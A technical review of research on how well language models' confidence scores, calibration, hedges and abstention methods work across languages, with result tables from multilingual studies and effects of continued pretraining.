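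*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* examines decision models, which are fine-tuned to return a probability for each option in a given set. Developers might use one to choose which software tool to call or to judge whether a request is harmful, and other software then acts on the answer if its probability is high enough. The study covers 25 of the 27 top open models on a public leaderboard. These have 26 to 57 billion parameters, and nearly all are built on Gemma 4 or a recent Qwen model. They are tested on 17 kinds of task, including exam questions, maths, reading, intent detection and toxicity.

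The comparison uses 1,880 English items and 23,746 matching items in 13 other languages. Accuracy was lower than in English for all 325 combinations of model and language, and in 301 of them confidence fell by less than accuracy. In English, the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only 0.4 points on average.

The table shows averages over the 25 models. The English AUROC varies between rows because some tests do not exist in every language.

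| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | AUROC, English → language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 0.895 → 0.853 |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 0.882 → 0.856 |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 0.880 → 0.856 |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 0.897 → 0.867 |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 0.882 → 0.868 |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 0.878 → 0.851 |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 0.898 → 0.877 |
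| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 0.890 → 0.877 |
| All 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 0.889 → 0.867 |

The averages don't show how much the loss varies with the starting model. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen 3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. A developer choosing a model for Tamil would learn more from which model it was built on than from its rank on the English leaderboard.

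The results also varied by question type. On knowledge questions, accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3, and for Tamil the difference between the two drops was 8.4 points. On reasoning questions, both fell by 1.4 points. This is plausibly because a maths problem contains most of the information needed to solve it, whereas a knowledge question depends on retrieving a fact, which often fails outside English.

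However, a language model translated many of the reasoning items, and these items were easier than human translations. On Cross-LogiQA, a reasoning test that people translated into all five languages used, accuracy fell by 2.7 points and confidence by 1.4, the same ratio as in the overall results.

Even if confidence on reasoning questions is stable across languages, it may not predict errors well. *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (Sychev, Goncharov et al., 2025) measured how well the spread of a model's answer probabilities predicted its errors on multiple-choice exam questions. AUROC was 0.73 in biology but only 0.55 in maths. So average confidence on maths questions could fall exactly in line with accuracy from one language to another and still be of little use for finding errors in either language.

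### Thresholds and temperatures for each language

For each decision model, *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* sets the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of accepted English answers are right. The models accept about 85% of English answers at that threshold. In the other languages, an average of 92.6% of the answers accepted at the same threshold are right. The models also accept fewer answers in Tamil, about 80%.

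A developer can set a separate threshold for each language using labelled answers in that language. On new items, accepted answers were right 93.7% of the time with 50 labelled items, 94.7% with 200, and 94.9% with 500. Most developers can afford to label a few hundred answers, but the stricter thresholds reject many more answers.

| Language | Accuracy of accepted answers, English threshold | Answers accepted, own 95% threshold |
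|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 90.0% | 60% |
| Swahili | 90.6% | 62% |
| Thai | 91.8% | 67% |
| Arabic | 92.4% | 72% |
| Chinese | 93.1% | 72% |
| German | 93.6% | 80% |

On items available in both English and Tamil, the models accept 86% of answers in English and 60% in Tamil at the same 95% standard. Out of 1,000 requests in each language, about 140 in English and 400 in Tamil would go to a person or a fallback system.

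Coverage falls partly because more answers are wrong and partly because confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well. Accuracy fell about half as much in Chinese as in Arabic, but AUROC fell almost twice as much, which is probably why coverage ended up the same in both languages. Labelling more items would make the threshold more precise but would not restore the lost coverage.

Temperature scaling corrects the confidence values themselves. It divides every logit by a single number, the temperature T, before converting the logits into probabilities:

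$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and lowers the model's confidence. The developer chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled answers. T doesn't change the model's answer, because the option with the highest logit stays highest.

Suppose a model answers three questions with two options each, and the logits of the two options differ by 4, 2 and 1. Its confidence in the three answers is 98%, 88% and 73%. A temperature of T = 2 lowers these values to 88%, 73% and 62%. The lower values may match the model's true success rate much better, but the answers are still in the same order. If the first answer was wrong and the third was right, the wrong one still ranks higher, so AUROC does not improve.

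When a question has four options, temperature scaling can change how a few answers rank by confidence, because the scaled confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other three options. The effect is usually tiny. Zhou and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B both before and after scaling.

This limit applies only within a language. If a system ranks Tamil and English answers together, giving each language its own temperature can lower all the Tamil scores relative to the English ones, which may improve the combined ranking.

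For the decision models, fitting the temperature T on 500 labelled items in each language reduced average ECE outside English from 0.041 to 0.029. Fitting it on 200 items reduced ECE to 0.032, and fitting it on 50 gave no improvement. A temperature fitted on English sometimes works almost as well. It reduced ECE from 0.040 to 0.030 for models built on Gemma 4, but raised it from 0.048 to 0.136 for the two built on Qwen 3.5. Even 500 items in the target language did not help those two, whose errors no single temperature could correct. In older experiments by Ahuja and colleagues, a temperature fitted on English reduced XLM-R's average ECE in other languages on the sentence test from 0.13 to 0.07, and one fitted to each language reduced it to 0.05.

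### Calibration before the last layer

Zhou and colleagues measured calibration in many more languages, using two human-translated sets of multiple-choice questions. MMMLU has exam questions in 15 languages, and Belebele has reading-comprehension questions in 122 language varieties. The table shows their MMMLU results for eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
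|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Phi-4 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

For every model, AUROC was lower in other languages than in English. Expected calibration error (ECE) was higher in other languages for every model except Olmo 3, which was badly calibrated in English too. The calibration gap between English and other languages was smaller for Qwen3, whose training text covers 119 languages, than for Qwen 2.5, whose training text covers 29.

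The direction of the calibration error varied by model. Aya, which Cohere built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. Llama was mostly underconfident outside English. In German, its average confidence was 34% and its accuracy 44%. A confidence threshold set on English would therefore tend to reject correct German answers from Llama, whereas with the decision models it accepts more wrong ones.

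Part of Llama's gap seems to come from the format of its answers. It got 4% of the Belebele questions right in Khmer and under 1% in Burmese, while random guessing among the four options would get 25%. This is probably because the researchers took the most probable token in the whole vocabulary as the answer, so anything other than an option letter counted as wrong. Llama's average confidence of 24% in Japanese fits this explanation, because if the probabilities of the four letters added up to 1, the highest would be at least 25%. Restricting the model to the four letters may therefore remove some of the measured error.

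Zhou and colleagues warn against interpreting calibration where accuracy is no better than chance. They also repeated the test on a smaller sample, scoring the full text of each option instead of its letter. Llama's ECE was then 0.20 in English and 0.27 in other languages, a gap of 0.07 compared with about 0.18 in the original test.

To find where calibration goes wrong, they used a version of the logit lens to record the probability each layer gave to the model's eventual answer. In English, calibration improved with depth and was best at the last layer, but in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in Llama and layer 26 of 32 in Aya. At Llama's layer 29, ECE was more than 0.13 lower than at the last layer in German and more than 0.16 lower in Hindi. They suggest that training centred on English has shaped the last layer to suit English output.

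The probability of the eventual answer generally rises through a model's layers, so a model that ends up overconfident will usually pass through a layer where its average confidence roughly matches its accuracy. That earlier layer can have a lower ECE than the final one without having better information about whether the answer is right. AUROC is a better test because it does not depend on average confidence.

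The method that Zhou and colleagues built on this finding is called LACE, for Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble. It works in three steps:

1. For each language, measure every layer's ECE on labelled answers and keep the layers that do better than the last one.
2. On a new question in that language, average the probabilities from those layers.
3. Optionally, rescale the result with a temperature fitted to that language.

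The table shows results on MMMLU, averaged over all 15 languages.

| Source of confidence | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Last layer, one temperature for all languages | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Best single layer for all languages | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| LACE | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| LACE with a temperature for each language | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.68 |

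Llama's earlier layers ranked answers better. The 70-billion-parameter version improved even more, with LACE raising its AUROC from 0.65 to 0.79. For Aya, LACE improved calibration but not ranking, so the earlier layers may only have supplied lower confidence values.

The comparison with temperature scaling also favours LACE, because LACE used 1,000 labelled answers per language to choose its layers, while the last layer used a single temperature for all languages. Fitting a separate temperature for each language would be fairer and could shrink LACE's advantage in calibration, but not the improvement in Llama's ranking. LACE might work with fewer labels, since using 500 per language selected nearly the same layers as using 1,000.

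On the maths problems, the gains varied greatly by language. Here the confidence score was the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, averaged over the answer. Switching from the last layer to the best one reduced Llama's ECE from 0.66 to 0.02 in Bengali, from 0.43 to 0.05 in French and from 0.18 to 0.12 in English. These figures are too favourable because the researchers picked each layer using the same answers on which they measured the error. Llama also solved only 18% of the Bengali problems in this sample, so a layer with low confidence in every answer would look well calibrated.

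On held-out answers, LACE halved average ECE outside English, from 0.38 to 0.19, but raised it in English from 0.15 to 0.18. On general-knowledge questions that Llama answered in its own words, ECE fell less outside English, from 0.26 to 0.21, and again rose slightly in English. A developer could avoid the increase in English by continuing to use the last layer for that language.

### Sending uncertain questions to a larger model

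Some systems save money by letting a small model answer first and passing the questions it is least confident about to a larger one. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) simulated this in English, Bengali, Hindi and Urdu. They paired small and larger versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, from 1 to 4 billion parameters. They measured confidence as the difference between the probabilities of the small model's top two options.

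Passing a question from a small model to a larger one helps only when the small model gets it wrong and the larger one gets it right. Low confidence identified these questions with an average AUROC of 0.71 on topic classification and 0.61 on reading comprehension. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, a set of hard exam questions, the average was 0.51, or almost chance. Even in the fifth of exam answers with the highest confidence, the small models were wrong 63% to 86% of the time.

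When half of all questions went to the larger model, choosing them by confidence beat choosing them at random by 2.5 to 5.6 points on topic classification and by 1.4 to 4.7 points on reading. On the exam questions, only Llama gained reliably, by about one point.

The signal also varied by language. For Qwen3 on reading, AUROC was 0.79 in English, 0.65 in Hindi, 0.64 in Urdu and 0.62 in Bengali. Llama's AUROC was 0.66 in English and about 0.54 in the other three languages, where its confidence was barely better than chance.

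The system ranked the questions from all four languages together, so how many of each language's questions went to the larger model depended on the small model's confidence in that language. The table compares this with equal quotas, where half the questions in each language go to the larger model. The figures are averages over the three model pairs and three tests.

| Language | Sent to larger model, one ranking | Accuracy, one ranking | Accuracy, equal quotas |
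|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Bengali | 53% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Hindi | 51% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 52% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

English lost the most from the single ranking, though it still had by far the highest accuracy. The split was most uneven for Qwen3 on reading, where 28% of English questions and 59% of Hindi ones went to the larger model. This was reasonable, since the small model was right on 72% of the English questions and only 43% of the Hindi ones. The pattern differed in other cases, and Bengali had the smallest share of questions sent to the larger model in three of the nine combinations of model and test. Equal quotas usually reduced overall accuracy very little.

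With Llama, the system allocated reading questions less sensibly. The larger model improved accuracy by 36 points in English and 23 in Bengali, yet the system sent it 68% of the Bengali questions and 42% of the English ones. The small model was less confident in Bengali, but the larger model was also weaker there, so it still got many of those questions wrong.

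## Sampled answers, stated confidence and refusals

Many commercial models return only text, so developers cannot read their hidden states and often cannot see their token probabilities. They can instead ask the same question several times and compare the answers, or ask the model how confident it is.

### Agreement between sampled answers

Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, measures how far a model's answers differ in meaning. The version in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) has three steps:

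1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Have a second model compare the answers, and put those that mean the same thing into one group.
3. Compute the entropy H of the groups, where p(c) is the share of answers in group c:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If they have ten different meanings, H is ln 10, or about 2.3.

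The second step requires a model that can read the language. Suppose a developer asks a model for the capital of Irion County ten times in Bengali. The right answer is Mertzon, a foreign name that the model might spell in more than one way in Bengali script.

| Ten sampled answers | Group sizes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Mertzon every time, in two spellings that the grouping model matches | 10 | 0 |
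| Mertzon every time, in two spellings that it fails to match | 6 and 4 | 0.67 |
| Mertzon six times and Harbor Beach four times | 6 and 4 | 0.67 |
| Harbor Beach every time | 10 | 0 |

In the second row, the model answers consistently and correctly, but its entropy is the same as if its answers were split between two towns. A detector that flags any entropy above 0.5 would reject this correct answer and accept Harbor Beach in the last row.

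Better grouping would fix the spelling problem. For example, a developer could translate the answers into English before comparing them. No grouping method can catch the repeated error, but asking the question again in English might.

Grouping can also make the opposite error and merge different answers. The version above treats any chain of matching answers as one group, so a single false match can combine two different names and hide real uncertainty. Grouping errors may partly explain why semantic entropy did worse than a simple comparison of wording on Datta and colleagues' Bengali questions about capitals.

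### Finding errors in 14 languages

*SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes Mu-SHROOM, a public competition to find the false parts of answers in 14 languages. For each language, a proficient organiser read Wikipedia pages, wrote a question about each and collected answers from open models (38 across all languages). At least three people then marked the parts of each answer that Wikipedia did not support. The 43 teams' systems had to mark the same parts. Their main score was intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters that both the system and most annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked.

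Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2025) entered an entropy-based method, described in *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3*. They drew 20 answers to each question from Llama 3.2 3B, then moved a short window along the answer under test and searched the samples for passages similar to the text in the window. A passage's score depended on how much its matches varied and how many samples lacked a match. The table compares the method's IoU with the IoU from marking every character as false and with the best team's IoU in each language.

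| Language | Mark everything | Entropy method | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Hindi | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Farsi | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Basque | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| English | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Chinese | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Swedish | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The method beat the baseline of marking everything in 11 of the 14 languages, though only slightly in English and Arabic. Its scores correlated less strongly with the annotators' judgements in English (0.21) than in Basque or Hindi (both 0.35). These results give no sign that the method works best in English.

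It is a weak test of semantic entropy, however. The samples all came from Llama 3.2 3B, so they measure Llama's uncertainty even when another model wrote the answer. Vemula and Krishnamurthy also used a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little variation between samples, and they calculated entropy from the similarity of passages instead of grouping them by meaning. Taken literally, their formula for this part of the score is highest when all 20 samples contain the identical passage, which is when entropy should be lowest.

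Systems that looked facts up did better. About 53% of submissions used retrieval, and a random submission that used it had a 70% chance of a higher IoU than a random one that didn't. In *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025) added outside knowledge to a method that compares samples. With that and a second method, they averaged an IoU of 0.53, compared with 0.37 for Vemula and Krishnamurthy.

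English ranked only 11th of the 14 languages by the teams' average IoU, but the languages are hard to compare. The organisers wrote different questions for each one, and about three quarters of the Hindi items have no equivalent in the other languages. Agreement between annotators was 0.87 in Italian and 0.49 in English, partly because English had more annotators. The number of teams also varied, from 21 for Catalan to 41 for English.

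The competition also can't show whether a detector can separate error-free answers from flawed ones, because the organisers deliberately picked answers that seemed to contain errors. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) counts only five error-free answers among 154 in English, and three among 150 in Chinese.

*When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) shows more clearly how one signal varies by language, because it compares two detectors on the same texts in 14 languages. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks false text above true text. Token probabilities scored 0.59 in English and 0.31 in German, while Qwen 2.5 32B, prompted with three examples to find the errors, scored 0.63 and 0.71. Token probabilities therefore performed poorly in German even though the errors there were not especially hard to find.

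### Confidence stated as a percentage

*MLINGCONF* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison of stated confidence across languages. GPT-4 translated the trivia, maths, common-sense and science questions from English into Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai. The table shows how well two models' stated confidence percentages predicted whether their answers were right, averaged over the four subjects.

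| Language | GPT-3.5 AUROC | GPT-3.5 ECE | Llama 3.1 8B AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Chinese | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Japanese | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Thai | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

GPT-3.5's confidence percentages ranked right answers above wrong ones as well in Thai as in English, but their calibration error was almost twice as large in Thai. A developer could correct much of that error with labelled Thai answers. Xue and colleagues conclude that calibration is best in English, although Llama's percentages were better calibrated in French than in English.

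They dropped questions whose translations differed in meaning, which removed 38% of the trivia set. That made the comparison cleaner, but it probably also removed questions with names that are hard to translate, where models may have the most trouble.

Xue and colleagues also had GPT-4 write questions about the society, geography and culture of Britain, the United States, France, China, Japan and Thailand. Models were most accurate, and their confidence most reliable, when they answered in the language of the place concerned. A system that identified the language associated with each question and answered in it did better than one that always used the same language. Because GPT-4 wrote the questions, they cover local facts that a large general-purpose model could already produce, so the results may be weak evidence about obscure ones.

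### How readers interpret hedges

People rarely state their confidence as a percentage. Like language models, they use phrases such as "probably" or "I think". Terranova and colleagues studied what such phrases convey in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin. They had GPT-5 mini write answers to 100 exam questions, using many wordings at each of several confidence levels, and selected 80 answers per language.

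Ten native speakers of each language then read the answers. For each answer, they set two sliders to the lowest and highest chance of being right that the model seemed to express. In the instructions, "I am quite sure the answer is A" had a range of 60% to 90%. The team fitted a probability distribution to the ranges for each phrase, because a single number would hide how much readers disagree.

The average range was 47% to 69% among Italian readers, 39% to 61% among English readers and 34% to 60% among Japanese readers. The groups differed most at the extremes. Italian and Hindi readers saw more confidence in the phrases meant to convey the least, and Japanese readers saw less confidence than any other group in the phrases meant to convey a lot.

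Politeness conventions may explain some of this. Terranova and colleagues cite linguistic research showing that Japanese speakers often soften statements to avoid sounding too assertive, while German, Mandarin and Hindi speakers tend to use more words that strengthen a claim. Japanese readers therefore have to judge how much of a hedge is politeness rather than doubt. They disagreed over whether one answer, which translates as "I really don't have confidence, but I'll go with B for now", expressed almost no confidence or moderate confidence.

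However, GPT-5 mini wrote a new set of phrases for each language instead of translating one set, so Italian readers may have seen more confidence because the Italian phrases were more confident. The team also excluded readers who gave a supposedly confident phrase a lower limit below 40%, or a supposedly doubtful one an upper limit above 60%. This removed three of the ten Hindi readers, and may have removed real differences in interpretation as well as careless answers.

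To score new phrases, the team compared each one with the most similar phrases that readers had already rated. This let them compare hedges with other signals from 23 models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. The letter probabilities were the best calibrated signal, followed by agreement between ten samples, hedges, and stated percentages, which were usually multiples of five. Asking for a hedge also seemed to disturb the models' underlying confidence. The average calibration error of the letter probabilities rose from 0.11 to 0.28 when the models had to add a hedge after seeing five examples.

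When questions had no answer options, hedges had a lower calibration error than average token probability (0.49 versus 0.54). But their AUROC was only 0.56, so hedges barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

By contrast, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that on open-ended questions, stated numbers are better calibrated than hedges, and that asking for a number several times and combining the results usually helps. Whether numbers or hedges are better calibrated may depend on how researchers convert hedges into numbers.

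Averaged over all methods, English was significantly better calibrated than every other language except French. Models were also more accurate in English, but language still predicted calibration after controlling for accuracy, so accuracy did not explain the whole gap. The gap was least consistent for stated percentages, with only 10 of 84 comparisons between languages significant, compared with 42 for hedges and 46 for letter probabilities. All seven languages have plenty of training text, so these results do not show how a Khmer speaker would interpret a hedge or whether a model would use one sensibly in Khmer.

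### Reasoning in English about questions in other languages

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they can reason in a different language from the question. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of measuring uncertainty in 22 languages, using two human-checked sets of multiple-choice questions. Telling the models to reason in English, while leaving the questions in the original language, made the uncertainty scores much better at predicting errors in low-resource languages and closed the gap with high-resource languages.

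Alfarano and colleagues conclude that models mostly understand questions in low-resource languages but are weak at generating text in them. For a developer, this is the easiest remedy so far, because it needs only a change to the prompt and no labels. It may not suit local questions, though. Xue and colleagues got their best results on those by using the local language, and multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can produce a local name unaided.

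The best method also depended on model size, with token probabilities working best in smaller models and stated uncertainty in larger ones. This could partly explain why stated percentages came last in the experiments of Terranova and colleagues, whose models had at most 32 billion parameters.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, found that stated confidence and agreement between samples work better together. Combining them with just two samples raised AUROC by up to 12 points on average and beat either signal alone, even when that signal used many more samples. The study compared subject areas but did not compare languages. The combination might be less useful for a model that confidently repeats the same wrong answer in Bengali, since both signals would fail together.

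### Doubts that never reach the user

Models misunderstand some questions, and the misunderstanding may be visible only in their reasoning. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (Kang and Kim, 2026) gives an example in Swahili. Two sisters adopt 7 kittens, then learn that their cats have had kittens too. Patchy has had three times as many as the sisters adopted, and Trixie has had 12, so the family now has 7 + 21 + 12 = 40 kittens.

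On a word problem about cats, the reasoning from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b included doubts about whether one phrase meant "to bring home" or "to drive home", and whether the seven animals were kittens or adult cats. The model then tripled the wrong number and got 36 kittens for Patchy. Its final reply, the only part most users see, showed the arithmetic and a total of 55 but none of these doubts.

To find more cases, Kang and Kim gave four models 125 simple maths problems in each of ten languages. They used GPT-5.5 to judge whether each wrong answer came from a serious misunderstanding of the question. It classified 358 of Qwen3 4B's 433 errors and 59 of gpt-oss-120b's 142 this way. In such cases, the models' reasoning often included doubts about the question's wording, but their replies were still confident.

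These counts could still be consistent with Alfarano and colleagues' view that understanding is mostly intact. Misunderstanding caused most of Qwen3 4B's errors, but the model made 433 errors in 1,250 attempts, so it could have understood most of the questions. The ten languages also included Yoruba and Zulu, in which models may understand much less.

A developer could search the reasoning for expressions of doubt and pass them on to the user. Kang and Kim looked for doubt only in wrong answers, so their figures don't measure how many false alarms this would cause. In the Swahili example, the model misread one phrase but expressed doubt about a different part of the question, so a warning would have been justified but would have pointed the user to the wrong place.

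Expressions of doubt may also mean different things in different languages. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to find patterns in models' reasoning about maths problems. When a model questioned its own interpretation of the problem, accuracy was higher in English but lower in most other languages. One explanation is that a model reasoning in English is checking its work, while one reasoning in Thai is more likely to be confused. A detector trained on English reasoning could therefore treat this questioning as a sign of a correct answer in languages where it is associated with errors.

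### Refusing to answer

A confidence score becomes useful when the system acts on it, for example by declining to answer. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested whether methods developed for English help models decline the right questions in other languages. They measured how often a model either answered correctly or declined a question it would have got wrong.

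With Aya-13B, a multilingual model, seven existing methods did 8.4 points worse on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Stated confidence did especially badly on exam questions, falling from 61.3% to 48.6%. In the low-resource languages, the model gave nearly every question the same confidence score, such as 0.8, so no threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones. This failure is much worse than the one Xue and colleagues found in Thai, where stated confidence was too high but still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

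Feng and colleagues proposed a method that draws on several languages:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It writes three comments on whether its answer is correct, each in a language related to that of the question.
3. It reads the comments and decides whether the answer is true. If it decides that it is false, the system declines to answer.

They chose related languages by averaging six measures of similarity, including grammar, sounds and geography. The table compares using related languages for the comments with three other choices of language. It shows the share of correct decisions, averaged over Bengali, Tamil, Nepali, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu and Kannada.

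| Language of the comments | Aya-13B, exam questions | Aya-13B, common sense | GPT-4, exam questions | GPT-4, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the question | 55.1% | 50.1% | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| English | 59.9% | 52.7% | 61.7% | 42.1% |
| Three random languages | 58.3% | 55.1% | 63.1% | 45.7% |
| Three related languages | 63.5% | 57.7% | 67.8% | 59.2% |

Related languages did best in all four tests. Random languages also beat the question's own language in three of them, so some of the gain comes from variety alone. Feng and colleagues found that decisions were most accurate when the comments contradicted one another, and related languages produced the most contradictions. English comments made GPT-4 worse on common-sense questions, so switching to English does not always help.

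These percentages are hard to judge without knowing how often the models were right. If a model answers 30% of questions correctly in Telugu, a system that declines every question makes the correct decision 70% of the time, which is more than any figure in the table. Feng and colleagues did not include such a system among the nine methods they used for comparison. The questions were also machine-translated, and the models are now old.

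In the closest recent follow-up, Alfarano and colleagues analyze how to set thresholds for declining questions in many languages. Kang and Kim instead train a model that can request an English translation of the question during its reasoning. The training rewards requests when translation is likely to make a clear difference. Qwen3 4B's average accuracy was 8.4 points higher with this method than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model requested a translation for about a fifth of questions, mostly in low-resource languages, including Yoruba and Zulu, which were not in its training examples.

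Asking a model whether it had understood the question was a less reliable way to decide when to translate. Training works well for maths and science, but translating a question about a Lao district would not help a model trained on no text about the place.

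## Effects of continued pretraining and instruction tuning

Continued pretraining can supply text about a place that the original training data lacked. It also changes which facts the model encodes and may change how its hidden states represent them, so a detector fitted to the original model may no longer work on the new one.

### Facts gained and lost in Basque training

The clearest evidence about facts comes from Basque, which makes up 0.035% of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, compared with 46% for English.

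*BERTAQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,756 trivia questions, each with three possible answers. About half are on local topics, such as where the Basque pelota champion Julian Retegi was born, and the rest are on global topics, such as who wrote the music for the James Bond films. The questions come from public sources in Basque, and professional translators put them into English, leaving out those that only a Basque speaker could answer. In English, GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 92% of the global questions and 72% of the local ones.

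The same research centre built a family of Basque models, *Latxa* (Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues, 2024), by continuing to pretrain Llama 2 on 4.2 billion tokens of Basque and 0.9 billion tokens of English, going through the text about twice. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) later trained Llama 3.1 8B in a similar way. The table shows accuracy on the English version of BertaQA before and after Basque training.

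| Starting model | Local questions | Global questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.5% → 47.7% | 64.3% → 53.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.6% → 56.6% | 70.4% → 67.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.2% → 62.6% | 77.7% → 73.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% → 61.7% | 75.6% → 76.1% |

The models learned local facts mainly from Basque text and could then use them in English, so knowledge can also transfer from a small language to a large one. The transfer was incomplete, as Llama 3.1 8B's score on local questions rose by 22 points in Basque, from 43.7% to 65.7%, but by 12.6 points in English. After training, it answered local questions best in Basque and global questions best in English.

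The smallest model lost the most, dropping 11 points on global questions. Llama 3.1 8B lost nothing on those questions, but its English score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell from 67.8% to 63.7%. These percentages fit a test of 270 questions, so the model got 11 fewer right, and some of that drop could be chance. Its scores also fell by up to 3.5 points on five other English tests, which makes a small general loss plausible.

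Training on the same Basque text improved the larger models more. The 7B model's average score on seven Basque test sets, where guessing would score 31%, rose from 32% to 41%, while the 70B model's rose from 36% to 61%.

Instruction tuning alone did not add local knowledge. Sainz and colleagues had the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B generate a million instructions with answers, translated them into Basque and trained the model on them. Its score rose from 51% to 64% on easy science questions in Basque but fell from 45% to 43% on local questions. Training the same chat model on ordinary Basque text instead raised the local score to 66%. A likely reason for the difference is that Llama could hardly generate instructions containing local facts it had not learned. Instructions written by Basque speakers might have supplied some of those facts.

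### Misjudging the changed facts

Suppose the original Llama gives the wrong birthplace for Retegi and the Basque-trained version gives the right one. A detector fitted to the original may have learned that the model usually gets questions about Basque athletes wrong, and would then flag the correct answer. The detector could also accept wrong answers if the original was reliable in an area of science where the Basque-trained version has lost facts.

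The accuracy figures give a rough idea of the errors a detector could make if it predicted perfectly which questions the original model answers correctly but learned nothing about the new model. On local questions in English, the original Llama 3.1 8B was right 49.1% of the time and the Basque-trained version 61.7%, so the detector would reject at least 12.6 of every 61.7 correct answers, or about one in five. For Llama 2 7B on global questions, at least 17% of the answers the detector accepted would be wrong.

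The true numbers of facts gained and lost could be higher, because a change in accuracy shows only the difference between them. Llama 3.1 8B could have gained many facts and lost about as many while its score on global questions stayed nearly constant. Neither paper reports which individual answers changed. Some of the changes would also come from lucky or unlucky guesses, since each question has only three options.

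A real probe uses hidden states rather than a stored list of questions. It should adjust to new facts without relabelling if it detects a general sign that the model has recalled something and further training preserves that sign, but it will not if it has mostly learned which topics are hard. Kadavath and colleagues did not test their English predictors on a model that had since learned new facts.

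A developer could also keep the detector on the original model and have that model read the new model's answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, probes detected hallucinations in other models' text almost as well as in their own model's, with AUROC typically within 0.02 to 0.04. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) also reports successful transfer between models on English trivia, but smaller detector models were generally worse at judging stronger models' answers. This could limit the approach for regional models. The Basque-trained Llama is stronger than the original on Basque pelota, for example, and the original may lack the knowledge to check its answers.

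### Changes in hidden states

Continued pretraining can also change the language in which a model seems to work internally. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compares Llama with Swallow, a version of Llama trained further on Japanese, layer by layer as they process Japanese. Llama's middle layers favour the English word for the answer, as Lu and colleagues found in Llama 3.2 3B, while Swallow's also give a noticeable probability to the Japanese word. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) finds that a Swallow model often has a stronger preference for Japanese than another model, CAT-Thinking, in early and middle layers, but that CAT-Thinking has a much stronger one in the final layers. A probe that works on layer 16 of the original model may therefore need a different layer after further training.

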